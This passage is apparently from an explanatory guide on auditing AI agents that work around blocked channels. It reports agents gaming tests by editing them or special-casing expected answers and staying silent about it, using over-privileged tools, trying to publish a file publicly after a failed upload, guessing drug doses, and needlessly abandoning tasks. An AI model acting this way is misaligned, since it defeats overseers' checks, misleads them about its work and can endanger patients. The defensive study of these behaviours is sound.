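Staffed channels can work. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba's customer service in which people took over chats that exceeded the AI's abilities. On average, they made up for the AI's limitations, although the chats took longer.

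### Narrowing the substitute

Some substitutes have no proper place in the agent's work, such as a stranger's misplaced access token or a colleague's payment card. Removing them is quick and doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Removing a substitute is much harder when the task needs it. The discharge agent uses the same tool to write both helpful questions and dangerous guesses in the chart, so removing the tool would prevent both.

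Blocking one workaround can also lead the agent to use another. Zhong and colleagues made test files read-only, which stopped agents from passing by editing them. This worked best on Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated that way. Agents could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero, but the agents solved fewer ordinary tasks.

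A milder measure is to label the powerful tools. Parkinson and colleagues added each tool's privilege level to its description, which reduced the use of unnecessarily powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. With most models, though, agents mainly delayed using these tools until the ordinary ones had failed. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege necessary was more likely to stop agents from using them at all. In the best case, the share of scenarios completed without a risky tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

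After removing a substitute, the auditor should repeat the search for routes and the channel-removal test, because the agent's next choice may be worse. For example, an agent that can no longer leave a question in the chart may guess the answer instead.

### Attaching the condition to the action

Protective conditions often exist only as steps in a procedure, so an agent that changes the procedure can lose them. Ma and colleagues designed ARGUS to attach the conditions to the sensitive action itself. For a file upload, it works as follows:

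1. The organisation writes a rule that an upload requires a successful scan and valid authorisation. The agent cannot change this rule.
2. ARGUS records evidence that each condition holds and ties it to the file's exact contents, its destination and the account. If the agent edits the file, the old scan no longer counts.
3. If the scanner fails, the agent can propose another series of steps. ARGUS rehearses them on copies and rejects the plan if any step would break a rule.
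4. Immediately before the upload, ARGUS checks the conditions again, whether the agent is following a rehearsed plan or calling a tool directly.

Calling a protective tool is not enough. For example, before an agent changes a file, ARGUS requires an exact, separate copy of the original, whichever tool made the copy.

The trial compared no enforcement, blocking alone, and blocking with help to recover. Four models each attempted 12 kinds of task under each arrangement, three times with the protective services working and three times with them failing, for a total of 864 runs. All 97 losses of protection occurred in the 288 runs without enforcement.

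A correctly built gate should produce exactly that zero, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. The trial therefore confirms that the gate worked on the actions it covered, but provides little evidence about a system with actions the designers forgot. The number of tasks the agents still finished is more informative. When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with recovery help, although the uncertainty range for the improvement included zero. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. DeepSeek V4 Pro hardly needed the help, and Qwen Plus gained less from it.

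The same recovery tools were available in all three arrangements. The help was trusted feedback and guidance on how to meet the conditions. ARGUS accepted only 23 rehearsed plans in the whole trial, so rehearsal alone can't explain the gains. An organisation might get much of the benefit from a simpler gate with good error messages. GitHub Next also recommends explaining rejected requests in detail, because this helps agents correct themselves.

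The check fails if the agent can get the same result without going through it. An agent that can run scripts can upload files without the upload tool, so the organisation has to put the check on the outgoing connection. The rule may also require the wrong evidence. A doctor can sign without noticing the conflict between the doses, so the discharge rule should require the doctor to choose one.

An AI classifier can catch workarounds that nobody has written a rule for. At Anthropic, when an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this and prompted the user for a decision. In the study with paid testers, it caught 89% of the dangerous commands, but on the records of Anthropic's security incidents, it would have blocked only 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 7% of an internal research model's. For a known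 condition such as the doctor's choice of dose, a fixed rule is better, with a classifier as backup.

### Instructing or training the agent to stop

Instructions take little effort to add and are sometimes very effective. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 coding tasks whose tests no correct program could pass. It cheated on 22 of 60 by writing code that treated a particular test as a special case. It cheated on only one when Ghosh added a sentence telling it not to do this, and on six when the added sentence said that a person would review the work. Neither sentence reduced its success on ordinary tasks.

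An auditor who has confirmed a workaround can name it in the instructions in the same way. This may not prevent other workarounds, and the effect depends on the task. Zhong and colleagues found that strict instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on short programming problems, but only from 66% to 54% on larger software repairs.

It also helps to ask the agent at the end of every run what it did. In Ghosh's main study, Sonnet and Opus volunteered nothing about their special cases in any of 52 cheating runs. When asked for a final report, models disclosed the special case in all 55 runs, including three by Haiku. A model with something to hide might answer less frankly, and the record of tool calls remains better evidence than the agent's answer.

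Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends wording a limit as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than a statement of fact ("You do not have internet access"), because the statement may be false. It also advises testers to confirm that each task is solvable. For the discharge agent, the hospital should write "do not choose between conflicting doses" and should not promise that a doctor will always be available. *AgentAbstain* likewise requires an agent that finds contradictory information to point it out and not carry out the disputed action.

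Training can teach agents to stop at blockers in a wider range of situations. Anthropic makes ordinary training tasks impossible by adding a legitimate blocker, then rewards the agent only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the blocker. This counteracts the usual incentive to finish by any means.

Anthropic had a few early versions of these tasks when it trained Claude Mythos 5. It was unsure of their quality, and weak evidence suggested they made the model lazier. The company trained one version of Mythos 5 with the tasks and another without them but with a penalty for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

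Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving the tasks out was a mistake. It no longer believes they were a major cause of laziness, and thinks their removal probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually poor behaviour. In a later experiment, it took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it with a broader set of alignment tasks. It then used 12 simulated scenarios to test for biased reasoning, such as arguing that a prohibition doesn't apply. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), the midway copy averaged about 5.2 before the broader training and about 2.8 after it, while the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1.

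That is a substantial improvement, but the measure covers how the model justifies its actions, not how often it works around a block. The broader set also included more than the few tasks Anthropic had left out. Because the released version differed in two ways, nobody can tell how much the penalty on questions contributed. The penalty could plausibly have taught the model to continue when it should have asked.

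Most organisations can't retrain the models they buy, but they can ask a supplier whether training rewards the model for stopping at a legitimate blocker. They can also choose between models by testing what each one does when the proper channel is removed.

### Approving the workaround

Some workarounds should become procedure. For example, when the backup service is down, an agent should be allowed to copy a file with an ordinary tool before changing it. Forbidding this would cause failures and protect nobody. Approving it also makes it visible to staff, who can then log and test it.

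People may approve a good result without specifying what made it safe. For example, the permission "The agent may make its own backup" omits the requirement to copy the file first. Approvals can also outlast the circumstances that justified them. In Alter's factory example, operators refused to give up a manual procedure that was meant to be temporary.

Ma and colleagues tested outdated permissions in separate scripted trials. The original ARGUS design let through all 112 actions whose authorisation had lapsed, changed or become impossible to check. A version that checked the current authorisation before each action stopped all 112. An approved workaround should therefore have an expiry date as well as conditions. It should also stay in the audit record, because Koppel and colleagues suspected that some hospital workarounds went unnoticed once staff accepted them as best practice.

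### When a remedy becomes the next block

All these remedies can make an agent less useful. After Chen and colleagues added their help tool, agents gave up on ten tasks where the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of the ten cases involved GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. Gomez found no overall drop in success. Agents solved 50.6% of problems without the channel and policy and 52.5% with both. The problem seems limited to certain models, and a tester can detect it by including some faults that clear on a second attempt.

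When an agent asks for permission too often, the requests become an obstacle and users work around them, much as clinicians closed pop-ups without reading them. According to Anthropic, 62% of its coding agent's users have at some point bypassed permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off.

The lesson from hospitals is to make the approved route easier than the workaround, since nurses usually asked the pharmacist when there was one on the unit. The same applies to the discharge agent and to the doctor who has to answer it. If replying to a page means finding a computer and logging in, a tired doctor may create another workaround by telling the ward to have the agent always use the lower dose.

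An agent that stops at every obstacle would also lose the resilience that GitHub Next values. The stopping rule should cover protective conditions and refusals by people. If ordinary information is missing, for example because a web page has moved, the agent should be free to look elsewhere without reporting it.

### The discharge agent's audit record

The hospital in the running example uses all five remedies. The auditor records the decision on one page, with invented results here.

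| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Agent and task | Discharge-summary agent, version 3, evening shift |
| Block | The chart gives two doses of a blood thinner. The agent can't reach the doctor or return the summary unfinished |
| Protective condition | The on-call doctor chooses the dose before the patient leaves |
| First test | 100 different charts, one run each, with no way to reach the doctor |
| What the agent did | Left a question in the chart note (55), drafted an order for one dose (17), guessed in the summary (11), omitted the drug (6), copied both doses without comment (4), asked the patient (2), used no workaround (5) |
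| Missing from the predictions | Copying both doses without comment |
| Channels supplied | A tool that pages the doctor and a tool that returns an unfinished summary to the discharge nurse |
| Substitute narrowed | The agent can no longer draft orders for blood thinners |
| Condition attached | The record system releases a summary only after a doctor has selected a dose for every conflict |
| Instruction added | Report both doses and choose neither. If nobody answers within 30 minutes, return the summary |
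| Workaround approved | A question in the chart note, as a copy of the page and never in place of it |
| Second test | 300 new charts. The doctor did not answer in half and declined to decide in the other half. The agent returned 291 summaries and tried to release nine, all of which the system blocked |
| Cost | The agent needlessly returned 2 of 100 summaries that had no conflict |
| Answering times | Half of pages answered within 6 minutes and 95% within 25 |
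| Remaining risks | A clinician may act on a guess in a chart note, or the doctor may choose a dose without opening the chart |
| Owner and expiry | The ward's medication safety lead. Approval ends after six months |

The nine blocked attempts show that the instruction wasn't enough. Without the release rule, about 3% of these patients could have gone home with a dose no doctor had chosen. The 300 runs alone can't establish that the rule is safe enough, because even with no failures in 300 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1%. The auditor therefore also has to try to release an unconfirmed dose through every tool that can write to the record.

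The chart note was the most common workaround and looked harmless, but nobody has to read a note by a particular time. The hospital therefore approved it only as a copy of a page sent to a named recipient with a deadline.

### When to repeat the audit

The expiry date is a backstop, and several events should trigger a new audit sooner:

- The supplier changes the model, or the hospital changes the instructions, the harness or a tool description.
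- The agent gains a tool or permission, or a search finds a new password or token that it can read.
- The hospital changes who answers pages or when, or gives the same doctor more agents.
- The log shows a workaround that is not in the record, or the release rule blocks a new kind of attempt.
- A patient goes home with a dose that no doctor chose.

Gradual changes are easier to miss. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking how long requests have been waiting, how many each reviewer handles and how often reviewers override the system. It also suggests inserting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. The hospital could occasionally page the doctor about an invented patient for whom both doses are wrong. If doctors start choosing one of the doses, the channel no longer protects patients, even if the doctors answer quickly. If doctors have too many requests,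 the hospital should add reviewers or pause less important agents.

The number of summaries the agent returns is also worth watching. *CHAP* treats frequent decisions not to act as a possible sign of missing tools or unclear policies. A sudden fall in returned summaries deserves as much attention, because although the charts may have improved, the agent may have found a workaround.
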